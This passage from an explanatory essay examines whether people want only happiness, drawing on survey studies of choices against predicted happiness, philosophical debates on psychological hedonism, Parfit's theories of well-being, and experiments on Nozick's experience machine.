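
*What Do People Want?* has changed since 2025. Another abstract, apparently later, reports 896 respondents and over half a million choices, again about 126 aspects. The *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (2026) is dated 27 May 2026. The values above come from the larger 2025 sample, so they may not match the revised ones.

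### Preferences or mistakes?

The simplest explanation is that people knowingly give up some happiness for other things they value. Christopher Hsee and his colleagues, who ran similar experiments before 2012, thought that people were choosing badly. In their theory of "lay rationalism", as summarised by Benjamin and colleagues, people making a choice put too much weight on reasons that look solid, such as pay, and too little on how they will feel. The theory fits very well with the tendency to choose money.

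Calling a choice a mistake because it brings less happiness assumes that happiness is what mattered in that choice. No survey could establish this assumption, but researchers can test whether people would call their own choices mistakes.

Only 7 per cent of the Cornell students said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret such a choice. Fewer than 1 per cent of the medical students thought they had made a mistake in their ranking. This is some evidence that the choices were not mistakes, but it is not decisive, since a student who overrates salary will presumably think that salary is a good reason for the choice.

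The cold-water experiment is a better comparison, because people who saw its two trials described side by side hardly ever chose the more painful one. In the 2012 surveys, everybody saw the options side by side, and many people chose one option just before or after saying the other would make them happier. If this is a mistake, people make it even when they can compare the options directly.

Weakness of will is another possible source of error. Benjamin and colleagues asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 per cent of cases this differed from the one they thought they would choose. But when the researchers used the answers about what people wanted to choose, the other aspects still mattered after accounting for happiness. Social pressure could also distort the answers. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues,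 2010), an earlier version of the study, points out that such pressure would probably discourage people from choosing money over happiness, but respondents did so anyway.

A stronger test would show people their own conflicting answers, tell them how happy others had been with each option, and let them choose again. The mistake theory would look right if most people switched to the happier option, and would be hard to maintain if they kept their choices. None of these studies did this. For now, the theory remains plausible for choices about money, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why a student would pick a programme that suits her partner.

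People may also be choosing what they think is best for their happiness in a broad sense, and the survey questions may be too narrow to capture it. A student may take "happier" to mean "more cheerful" and leave out the satisfaction of a successful career. This explains some of the gap. In Denver, 11 per cent of answers conflicted when the question was about life satisfaction, compared with 17 per cent for each of the two questions about happiness.

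The residency study tested whether students were accepting a few unpleasant years for the sake of a happier life afterwards. The researchers also asked students how happy they would be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and in retirement, then combined the answers using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. Even so, the resulting trade-offs were far from those in the students' rankings, and typically further away than those implied by the ladder question alone. Combining happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder was not statistically significantly better than using the ladder alone.

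Benjamin and his co-authors accept that answers to a rich enough set of questions should in principle match people's choices closely. But a measure that included prestige, a partner's wishes and everything else people consider would no longer measure how they feel. Anyone who defends the broad sense of happiness this way in effect concedes that people value things other than how they feel.

### How much of this concerns the wider world

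Most of the other things, such as purpose, control, status and career prospects, are still parts of the chooser's own life. So are many of the 126 aspects. Even the items about other people often include the respondent. For example, slides for *What Do People Want?* (2024) list "the happiness of you and your family" and "your ability to protect your loved ones" among the ten most valued.

The scenario that came closest to testing a preference about things the person will never see set a career with a legacy, including influence and fame after death, against an easier life with more income. Some people chose the legacy even though they expected to be happier with the easier life, but more people did the reverse. Among the Denver patients, 2 per cent chose the legacy against their predicted happiness and 14 per cent chose the easier life against it. At Cornell the figures were 8 and 17 per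 cent.

A small pilot at the end of the Cornell study also supports this. Students compared a world in which women had gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they hadn't. Some chose the world with the freedoms even though they expected to be happier in the other one, and they outnumbered the students who did the opposite. A man who answered this way was presumably thinking mostly of other people, though a woman may have been thinking of her own freedom.

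The 2025 survey put prosocial aspects, global public goods and status in the bottom tenth. This is evidence that most people would rather improve things for their own families than for the world at large, but not that they are indifferent to the world. Hebrew University's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes the more recent version and mentions a comparison between being able to walk up a flight of stairs and "the knowledge that your country is upholding democratic norms". Someone could want that knowledge for the reassurance it brings, without caring much about the norms.

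Children's health has a similar ambiguity. It had the highest value, and the instructions to hold everything else fixed imply that the parent gets no happier when the child gets healthier. But parents answering quickly online may not have imagined this, since they would normally expect to know how their children were. To separate the child's health from the parent's peace of mind, a survey would have to offer a choice like the one between the real and the forged letters.

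## Preferences about things outside one's own mind

If a survey let parents choose between the real and the forged letters, a sceptic could still say that parents pick the real ones only because the thought of a healthy child pleases them more. The sceptic could likewise say that people nurse a sick friend or give to charity only because helping makes them feel good. If every choice is like this, people want the world to be a certain way only as a means to some feeling, and a machine that predicted feelings well enough would account for everything people value.

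Philosophers call this view psychological hedonism. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, separates two versions of it. Intrinsic hedonism is the claim that people want only their own pleasure, including freedom from pain, for its own sake. They want other things too, but only because they expect pleasure from them. Reductive hedonism is the more extreme claim that every desire is really a desire for pleasure, so a woman who says she wants a new watch wants only the pleasure she associates with owning one. Intrinsic hedonism is the more plausible of the two, and the best argument for it goes roughly like this:

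1. When people get something they wanted, including something good for another person, they normally feel pleased.
2. They can usually tell beforehand what will please them.
3. The best explanation is that people come to want things because of the pleasure they expect from them.
4. So people want other things only as a means to their own pleasure.

People often misjudge how strong or lasting a feeling will be, but they usually know whether they will be pleased at all, so premise 2 is close enough to the truth. The argument depends mostly on premise 3.

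### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, argued that people take pleasure in getting something only if they already want the thing itself. If people had no more appetite for food than for stones, he wrote, they would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone. Likewise, a parent who didn't care how the child was doing would get no pleasure from good news in a letter.

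The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that Butler's point does not refute hedonism, though many philosophers have thought it does, because the pleasure and the expectation of pleasure can come at different times. Suppose a man hears from friends that volunteering at a shelter is very satisfying. He starts wanting to volunteer because he expects to enjoy it, and he then enjoys it because he is doing something he wanted to do. His pleasure depends on a prior desire, as Butler said, but that desire came from an expectation of pleasure, which is what hedonism claims.

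Lord Kames, a Scottish jurist, had tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that someone with no desire to do a kind deed can't expect pleasure from it, so the desire must come before the expectation. The volunteer is a counterexample to this too, since his friends had told him he would enjoy volunteering. Tilley points out that people can also expect pleasure from something new because it resembles things they have enjoyed before.

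Tilley uses Butler's point more modestly. If a person is pleased because she got what she wanted, getting it explains the pleasure, wherever the desire came from. A parent who loves the child for the child's own sake will be glad to hear that the child is well, and so will a parent who only wanted a warm feeling, so their gladness doesn't show which kind of parent they are. If both theories predict that people will be pleased 95% of the time when they get what they want, finding that they are pleased that often doesn't change the odds between the theories. The step from premise 1 to premise 3 therefore fails, and hedonism needs other support.

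This requires only that some pleasures depend on a prior desire. Others, such as the pleasure of a cool breeze, plainly don't.

Reductive hedonists can reply that a "desire for food" was a desire for the pleasure of food all along. A reader's comment under an online copy of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes close to this position. When the commenter meets somebody who values a thing that others don't, he thinks "it must make him happy to value that". He concedes that this makes happiness everyone's final goal by definition, not because of any evidence. Defended this way, the theory no longer rules out any choice. A parent is pursuing happiness whether they pick the world with the healthy child or the other one. Anyone who wanted to predict the choice would still have to find out that it depends on the child.

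### The joy of discovery in a pill

Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, begins *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him such pills were probably possible but he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real scientific work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

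If Yudkowsky wanted to make discoveries only for the joy of it, the news that a pill offered more joy for less work should have made him want the pill. Instead, it made him more determined to avoid it. A hedonist can't blame this on a bad forecast, since Yudkowsky accepts, for the sake of argument, Stock's forecast of how the pills would feel.

The hedonist can say that the idea of living on such pills disgusts Yudkowsky now, and that he refuses in order to escape the disgust. This reply shifts from the satisfaction he would feel while living an outcome to what he feels when considering it. The idea may well disgust him, but the hedonist still has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that he wants the discoveries to be real. He also says that he wouldn't enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that he was in one.

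A hedonist who replies this way mistakes a feeling that causes a choice for the thing chosen. A driver who brakes hard when a cyclist swerves in front of her is moved by fear and feels relief afterward, but she is trying to keep the cyclist from getting hurt. If she were only trying to get rid of the fear, a fast enough sedative would suit her just as well. Similarly, a parent may choose world A because the thought of a healthy child is pleasant. Taking pleasure in that thought is different from thinking about one's own future pleasure, and only the second would make the parent's own feelings the goal.

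Yudkowsky adds that a person can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. To establish their view, hedonists therefore have to show that happiness is the only thing people want for its own sake. Showing that it plays a part in every decision, or even the most important part, isn't enough. The Cornell students gave happiness far more weight than anything else when they chose, but they may also have wanted other things for their own sake.

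He also thinks that feelings matter. He decides that he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences at some point. He can still have preferences about things outside his own mind, because the people can be other people. For instance, much of what the parent wants is for the child to feel well.

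Hedonism is a claim about everyone, so even one report like Yudkowsky's would refute it if it were accurate. But he is describing what he would do with a hypothetical pill, and he might be wrong about himself.

### Paying for something one will never learn about

Wills are a more ordinary case. Suppose a widow wants to leave £50,000 to the hospital in the town where she was born. An honest lawyer charges £2,000 to carry out her wishes. A dishonest one charges nothing, but will keep the £50,000 when she dies. He also offers her a harmless pill that would make her forget his plan and trust him completely. Whichever lawyer she hires, she will enjoy the same confidence in her gift for the rest of her life and never learn what happened to the money. If she hires the dishonest one, she will also have an extra £2,000 to spend.

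The pleasure of having been generous is the same in both cases, so it can't affect the choice. The widow would feel discomfort at knowingly hiring a thief until the pill worked. If she wants only to feel good, she should hire the thief when the pleasure that the extra £2,000 would buy is greater than this discomfort, and the honest lawyer when it is smaller. A pill that worked in one second instead of one hour would make the discomfort much smaller, so if she had chosen the honest lawyer, she should switch to the thief once the pill is fast enough.

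If she wants the hospital to have the money, a faster pill gives her no reason to change her mind. She might still refuse to pay the honest lawyer if his fee became absurd, but the fee is a cost to her on either theory, so the theories differ only on whether the pill's speed should matter to her. Nobody can run this experiment, but it seems very likely that many people making a will would consider the pill's speed irrelevant.

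Some donors may care only about the pleasant feeling and would take the faster pill. Hedonism could be true of them, and of some gifts from people who are more generous at other times.

### Which fulfilled desires are good for a person

A further question is whether getting what one wants in the outside world makes one's life go better. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, what is good for a person is whatever would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout life. On objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them.

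Parfit further divides hedonists into narrow hedonists and preference-hedonists. Narrow hedonists think that pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience. Parfit objects that satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Preference-hedonists say that one experience is better for a person than another if the person knows what both are like and prefers the first. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Euphoria is more pleasant in the ordinary sense, but a preference-hedonist can say that thinking in torment was better for Freud.

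Preference-hedonism counts only people's preferences about what they can find in their own minds by introspection. The simplest desire-fulfilment theory, which Parfit calls the unrestricted theory, counts every desire a person has. He rejects it because of a case known as the stranger on the train. He imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

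According to Heathwood, the train comes from an earlier version of the case in the same book. In the 1984 text, Parfit has forgotten the meeting by the time the stranger recovers, so someone could reply that Parfit no longer wants the stranger to recover. In the corrected edition of 1987, Parfit writes only that he doesn't know about the recovery.

Parfit prefers what he calls the success theory, which counts only people's desires about their own lives. It differs from preference-hedonism because a person's life includes facts that the person can't detect. If someone strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and they deceive him without his ever finding out, the success theory implies that his life is worse.

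| Theory | What makes your life go better | A stranger you wanted to recover does so, and you never know | Other people deceive you, and you never know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hedonism | More pleasure and less pain, as two distinctive kinds of experience | No effect | No effect |
| Preference-hedonism | Having the experiences you prefer | No effect | No effect |
| Unrestricted desire-fulfilment | Getting anything you want | Better | Worse |
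| Success theory | Getting what you want for your own life | No effect | Worse |

### The problem of scope

The stranger's recovery is one example of a general difficulty for desire theories, which philosophers call the scope problem. People want peace in countries they will never visit and the survival of species they will never see, and most of these desires seem to have little to do with their own good. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, wrote that desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects don't affect a person's well-being. The unrestricted theory even implies that people could improve their own lives by coming to care strongly about distant things that were going to turn out well anyway.

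The success theory is one way to limit the scope, but it can be hard to say which desires are about one's own life. The exile who can't communicate with his children might claim that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit answers that this isn't really a desire about his own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. In the same way, nothing happens to the exile when an avalanche kills his child.

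Mark Overvold, another desire theorist, proposed a stricter test, on which a desire counts only if what the person wants couldn't be the case at a given time unless the person existed then. This excludes the stranger's recovery and everything that happens after death. Parfit thinks a success theorist shouldn't exclude the dead. He argues that if it doesn't matter that the exile will never know how his children fared, it can't matter that he has died, because death only guarantees that he will never know. So if the widow's gift was one of the main aims of her life, the success theory implies that a lawyer who steals it after her death makes her life worse, while on Overvold's test the theft is irrelevant to her good.

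Sports fans are a problem for both theories. Heathwood points out that some people want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves. A win seems good for these fans, but it isn't an event in their own lives, and it could happen without them.

Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, therefore limits the benefit to cases where a person wants something, gets it, and believes that she has got it. He calls this the subjective satisfaction of a desire, and holds that pleasure consists in it. On his view, the fan who learns of the victory benefits, while the man who never hears about the stranger doesn't. One surprising result is that the best versions of hedonism and the desire theory are the same theory.

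If belief is enough for this kind of satisfaction, however, the parent with the forged letters benefits as much as if they were real. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* also requires awareness, but it avoids this problem by counting only desires that are in fact fulfilled. On this view, the parent with the forged letters gets no benefit from them. A parent whose child is well, but who is unaware of it because the real letters were lost in the post, doesn't benefit either.

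Any theory that requires awareness has trouble with secret betrayals. Suppose a man's wife has an affair, which he would hate, but he never finds out and it never affects anything else he cares about. Heathwood acknowledges that some philosophers think the affair harms him, and that if they are right, the awareness requirement fails. Others would drop the requirement and accept that the stranger's recovery is good for the person who wanted it, even if that person never hears of it, which Parfit found implausible.

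Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes asking for whose sake a person wants something. A father can want his child to win an award for the child's sake or for his own. Barrett suggests that something is good for a person only to the extent that they want it for their own sake. This test handles the case of the stranger well, since Parfit presumably wanted the recovery for the stranger's sake, and it can include the fan's preference.

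The case of a father who wants the award purely for the child's sake is less clear. Heathwood objects to similar proposals because devoted parents do seem to benefit when their children thrive. Barrett could reply that most parents want such things for the parents' own sake as well as the child's. But if wanting something "for my own sake" just means wanting it because it would be good for me, the proposal assumes an answer to the question it was meant to settle. Heathwood says the scope problem still has no generally accepted solution.

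### What is good for a person and what the person values

None of these disputes is about what people want. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, and his objection to the unrestricted theory depends on that. The theories in the table disagree only about whether the recovery was good for him. A machine that served his values would help the stranger if it could, without first deciding which theory was right. (It would still need some way to represent the stranger, and not merely news about him, which is a separate difficulty.)

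Heathwood himself separates the two questions. He thinks that if he accepted the billionaire's offer of a new life and a pill that would make him want it, he would be better off than in his current life, because the new life would fulfil more of the desires he had while living it. He still wouldn't take the offer, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

Judging the new life by the desires he has today could avoid this result, but it creates two problems. Heathwood points out that the same rule would make an unfamiliar dish that you would love worse for you than your usual dinner, which barely excites you, simply because you don't yet want to try it. The rule also makes the verdict depend on his choice, since the new life would count as worse than his old one if he turned it down and better if he accepted it.

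The difference also matters when people knowingly give something up for others. The widow could have spent the £50,000 on herself. If whatever she most wants, knowing all the facts, is best for her, then her bequest isn't a sacrifice, and no informed, voluntary act could be one. Overvold raised this objection to desire theories. Heathwood replies that the outcome a person most prefers can still leave her with fewer fulfilled desires overall than another would have. On his view, the widow can prefer the bequest to every alternative even though it isn't best for her.

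A machine that treated these questions as the same could serve her badly. Suppose its designers accept a theory that only her experiences can be good for her, and tell the machine to do whatever is best for her. It should then recommend the dishonest lawyer, since she would feel just as confident about her gift and have £2,000 more, even though hiring the honest one would serve what she values.

Designers sometimes have to consider what is good for a person. A client may ask a machine to do what is good for them, and a machine that helps look after a small child can't simply carry out the child's wishes. Designers also face this question when a machine acts for many people at once. Suppose two patients need the same scarce treatment, and one has ten devoted friends while the other has none. A machine that added up everyone's preferences would favor the patient with friends. Anyone who thinks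 this unfair needs a way to tell how much the treatment would benefit each patient, apart from how much other people want them to have it.

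## The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could supply a whole life of comforting false beliefs like the one the widow's dishonest lawyer offered her. He asked whether anyone would use it, expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. For decades most philosophers thought he had refuted hedonism. Since about 2010, experiments have made the argument look much weaker as a refutation, though more of the argument holds up than some of the experimenters claim.

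### Nozick's two versions

In the 1974 version, from Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Scientists stimulate it so that it feels to you as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While you are in the tank, you think everything is really happening.

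Nozick adds conditions to exclude irrelevant reasons for refusing. Everyone else can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out for their sake, and he sets aside the question of who would maintain the machines. He also dismisses any distress you might feel just before plugging in, because it would be brief and trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Finally, the machine confines them to a world made by other people, with no contact with any deeper reality.

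Nozick then tries to repair the machine. A "transformation machine" would first turn you into the sort of person you would like to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. He thinks the most disturbing thing about all these machines is that they live our lives for us. The result machine helps separate preferences for an outcome from preferences for bringing it about oneself. A parent who wants a distant child to be well would presumably be delighted with a machine that kept the child well, but someone who wants to write a novel would not be satisfied if a machine wrote it.

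In the 1989 version, from *The Examined Life*, you enter the machine for the rest of your life, with no breaks, and forget having entered. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines. Nozick asks whether a life inside would be the best possible life, or tied for best, as it should be if only experience matters. He explicitly sets aside whether it would be better than a life of torture and whether a short visit would do any harm.

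Someone might say that people just want the pleasant feeling of being in touch with reality. Nozick replies that the machine can provide this feeling too. He also imagines everyone you care about floating in the same tank and sharing a single illusion. He finds this less objectionable, but still objectionable.

In the same text, Nozick gives a case without a machine. He writes that few of us would want our children to have very satisfying lives that depended on deceptions they never discovered. For example, the critics who praise their art are pretending, their partners are secretly unfaithful, and their own children detest them. Someone living this way takes pleasure in his work and family because he thinks the praise and love are real, and he wants them to be real.

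### The argument in premises

Nozick's argument can be set out like this:

1. Most people who understood the offer would refuse to enter the machine for life.
2. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
3. If people value something for its own sake, it matters apart from its effect on their experience.
4. So something matters besides experience.

The experiments mostly concern the first two premises. The third requires distinguishing what people value from what is good for them.

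### How many people refuse

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter description in 2018 and found that 71 per cent refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question in PhilPapers' 2020 survey (*Survey Results*), 77 per cent said or leaned towards saying that they would not enter, 13 per cent that they would, and the rest gave some other answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, say that they left readers to fill in the details of the machine, and that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational.

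The majority who refuse can be much smaller. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 Americans recruited online to consider a permanent place in a machine that was "vastly more enjoyable and varied" than normal life and free of its health problems. In the scenario, they had already tried the machine without noticing that they were in it. Asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others, only 58 per cent refused.

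Some people refuse to plug in for reasons that Nozick told them to set aside, such as a worry that the machine will break down or be less enjoyable than promised. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Weijers found it in 34 per cent of the students who chose reality, and thought another 10 per cent had overactive imaginations because they gave reasons such as the machine seeming scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this second group may have been making Nozick's own point about an artificial world.

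If the two groups don't overlap, removing them leaves about 37 students who chose reality and 13 who chose the machine, so 74 per cent still refuse. This assumes that nobody who chose the machine had misread the scenario, but it suggests that distrust of the machine explains only some of the refusals.

Some philosophers have also doubted that the machine would work as described. Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that it couldn't provide the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive at language and facial expressions. Christopher Belshaw argued that making a very ordinary person believe he was a great novelist would require changing his mind so much that he might no longer be the same person. Bramble rejects what Nozick asks readers to suppose. Belshaw's objection is harder to dismiss, because even someone who cares only about his own pleasure has a good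 reason to refuse if he thinks the machine would replace him with somebody else.

Philosophical training doesn't seem to remove these problems. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* tested philosophers on several versions of the scenario and found them only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among participants who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople showed some failure of imagination.

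### The pull of a familiar life

The most influential alternative explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with two older studies. In one, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance, although about half would be expected to have received the reward they liked less. In the other, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with expensive, reliable power preferred to keep it, and so did about 60 per cent of those with cheap, unreliable power. Only 6 per cent of each group wanted what the other group had.

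Nozick asks readers whether they would give up the only life they know to enter the machine, so they might refuse even if they didn't care whether their experiences were real. One way to check is to ask people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. According to a page on the EA Forum, Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene independently suggested this, and both suspected that most people would also refuse to leave.

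De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, ran the experiment with undergraduates who hadn't studied philosophy, about 24 in each group. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake and your whole life has been a computer program. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged.

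Of the students who were told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to return to reality. Another group was told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only 13 per cent chose to leave the machine. In a third group, told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to leave. In another version, De Brigard told participants that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", without saying whether it was better or worse, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

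De Brigard concludes that people are reluctant to leave the life they have been living, real or virtual, and that their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is therefore not evidence that they value reality. The Monaco result is the most striking, because those students could have had both wealth and reality, but 12 out of 24 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the often-quoted 13 per cent as the result of reversing Nozick's question, but those students were choosing between a machine and a prison.

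### Choosing for a stranger

Reversing the question doesn't remove the bias, because the machine then becomes the familiar option. Weijers tried to make neither option the familiar one. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. Boris must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society.

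Of nearly 80 students, 54.5 per cent chose the machine for Boris, compared with the 16 per cent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's scenario. In his 2018 slides, Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points of this difference to removing distractions from Nozick's wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to making neither life more familiar than the other. The last change also made a difference of about 12 points in an earlier run of the experiment, where 75 of 124 students chose the machine when Boris had already lived both lives and 45 of 93 chose it when he hadn't.

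Löhr mentions in the abstract that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. They may be more objective about other people, but it is equally possible that they don't know what the stranger wants and assume pleasure is a safe recommendation for anyone.

In 2011, the philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's experiments used small groups, that De Brigard gave little information about how he had run them, and that people filling in a survey can't put themselves in the position of someone facing such an offer. More interestingly, Smith argued that people who unplugged would lose specific things they love, and would have to make new friends and get used to a new place. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, summarises Smith as concluding that reluctance to unplug is a rational attachment to things of value, not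 a bias. When Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries and told them they would have to start life anew in reality, 71 per cent preferred to stay in the machine.

Smith's explanation is plausible for Nozick's original scenario, in which people would be leaving their real friends. It fits the reversed scenarios less well, because the friends in those scenarios were part of a program. Someone who stays in the program for these friends prefers the continued experience of old friends to the company of real strangers. Perhaps people who grew up with simulated friends would love them anyway. If so, they would be attached to something other than their own pleasure, but not to contact with reality in Nozick's sense.

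### When both lives are equally pleasant

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the case of Boris tests the wrong thing. His life in the machine will be far more enjoyable, so someone could recommend the machine and still think that reality is good for him, but not good enough to make up for the lost pleasure. Cosker-Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". De Brigard's results fit this view well, since far more students chose the machine over a prison than over a life in Monaco.

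Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Half of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in each life, the machine would never break down, and he knew all this before choosing. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

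Respondents couldn't say that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission severely undermines the study. A referee had already raised the same point, and Cosker-Rowland replied that only one of the 73 respondents wrote that it made no difference, and that people with no preference should have divided about equally between the boxes.

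A better objection in the encyclopedia is the freebie problem. Suppose a respondent is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure is good for Boris. There is still a 1 per cent chance that reality is good for him too, and he loses no pleasure by living in it, so the sensible choice is the real life. More than 90 per cent of people could therefore choose reality even if hardly any of them thought it mattered much. Cosker-Rowland's result shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless. To measure how much they value it, a researcher has to make them choose between reality and greater pleasure, as Nozick did.

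### What the results imply together

A simple model helps compare these experiments. Let r be how much a person values contact with reality for its own sake, b how strongly they prefer whichever life is familiar, and g the difference in pleasure between the two lives. Suppose people add these up and choose the life with the higher total.

| Scenario | The person prefers reality if | Chose reality |
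|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine (Weijers's students) | r + b > g | 84% |
| Leave the machine, no details | r > b | 54% |
| Leave the machine for a very different life | r > b, with b larger | 41% |
| Leave the machine for prison | r > b + g | 13% |
| Leave the machine for Monaco | r + g > b | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | r > g | 45% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | r > 0 | 90% |

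If people cared nothing for reality, r would be zero, and nobody with any attachment to a familiar life would unplug without being told what was outside. More than half of De Brigard's students did. If familiarity had no effect, b would be zero, and close to 90 per cent should have unplugged, the share who chose reality for Boris when both lives were equally pleasant. The figures suggest that many people value reality and also prefer a familiar life. But some of De Brigard's students may have been curious, or may have assumed that their real lives would be better, and the samples differ too much to estimate r exactly.

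The table also shows why Nozick's own scenario is a poor measure of how much people value reality. His readers refuse if r and b together outweigh the pleasure, so a strong attachment to their present lives would be enough to make them refuse. De Brigard and Weijers are right that the 84 per cent doesn't establish that people value reality, since familiarity could produce the same answer. But this doesn't establish that reality is worth nothing to them. Weijers says only, in his abstract, that his version provides no strong evidence for or against the view that well-being depends entirely on mental states.

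Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly argues that people's answers are calculations about pay-offs and trade-offs, not direct intuitions about what is good for them. On this view, people who agree about what is valuable can give different answers because the scenarios offer different trade-offs.

### Other people, pills and pure pleasure

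People who want contact with reality may mainly want contact with particular people. In his 2018 study, Weijers gave another 101 Americans the same offer of a permanent place in a machine, but added that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. The respondents would never meet them again, whether they accepted or refused. With this addition, 32 per cent refused, compared with 58 per cent without it.

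Both groups would experience enhanced versions of their family and friends inside the machine, so only the life outside it differed. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But a life without family or friends is also lonelier, so a hedonist would expect more people to leave it. The result could reflect love for those people, dread of loneliness or both. It still counts against the idea that most people refuse the machine because they value reality in general. They may refuse because they have preferences about a few people and projects, and the machine would separate them from all of these at once.

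Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes the pill still perceives the real world, but with feelings that may not suit the situation. We would expect the increase if people value contact with reality, since the pill takes away less of it. We would also expect it if people found a pill less strange than a tank, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

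In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Katelin Inglis asked about a different machine, which gives constant pleasure, like a heroin high, without any virtual world. Every sentient being is plugged into it. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents said that this was a good future that we should try to achieve. The result is evidence against the view that pleasure is all people want for the world, but it is weak evidence that they value contact with reality. Respondents may have found such a life boring or disgusting, and they were judging everybody's future instead of choosing their own.

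### If past pleasure produced the wish for reality

Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism in 2000 by arguing that pleasure determines how all our desires form. If people have come to want contact with the real world because dealing with it has usually brought them pleasure, they might refuse the machine out of habit, even though it would give them more pleasure.

Even if people came to want contact with reality because it was pleasant, that would not show that they want only pleasure. They could now want that contact for its own sake, just as the volunteer at the shelter, who began helping because he expected to enjoy it, may now care whether the residents have somewhere to sleep.

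Silverstein's point is stronger against the claim that contact with reality is good for people. If past pleasure fully explains why people want this contact, their wanting it is not evidence that it is valuable in itself. The same could be said of many other desires that people would keep even after learning where they came from.

A weaker version, which is easier to test, is that people may refuse because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant, even though Nozick tells them to ignore a few moments of distress. People put off going to the dentist for similar reasons. An experimenter could offer to remove the distress beforehand and see how many still refused, much as the widow's pill could work in a second instead of an hour.

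### Whether a virtual life could be real

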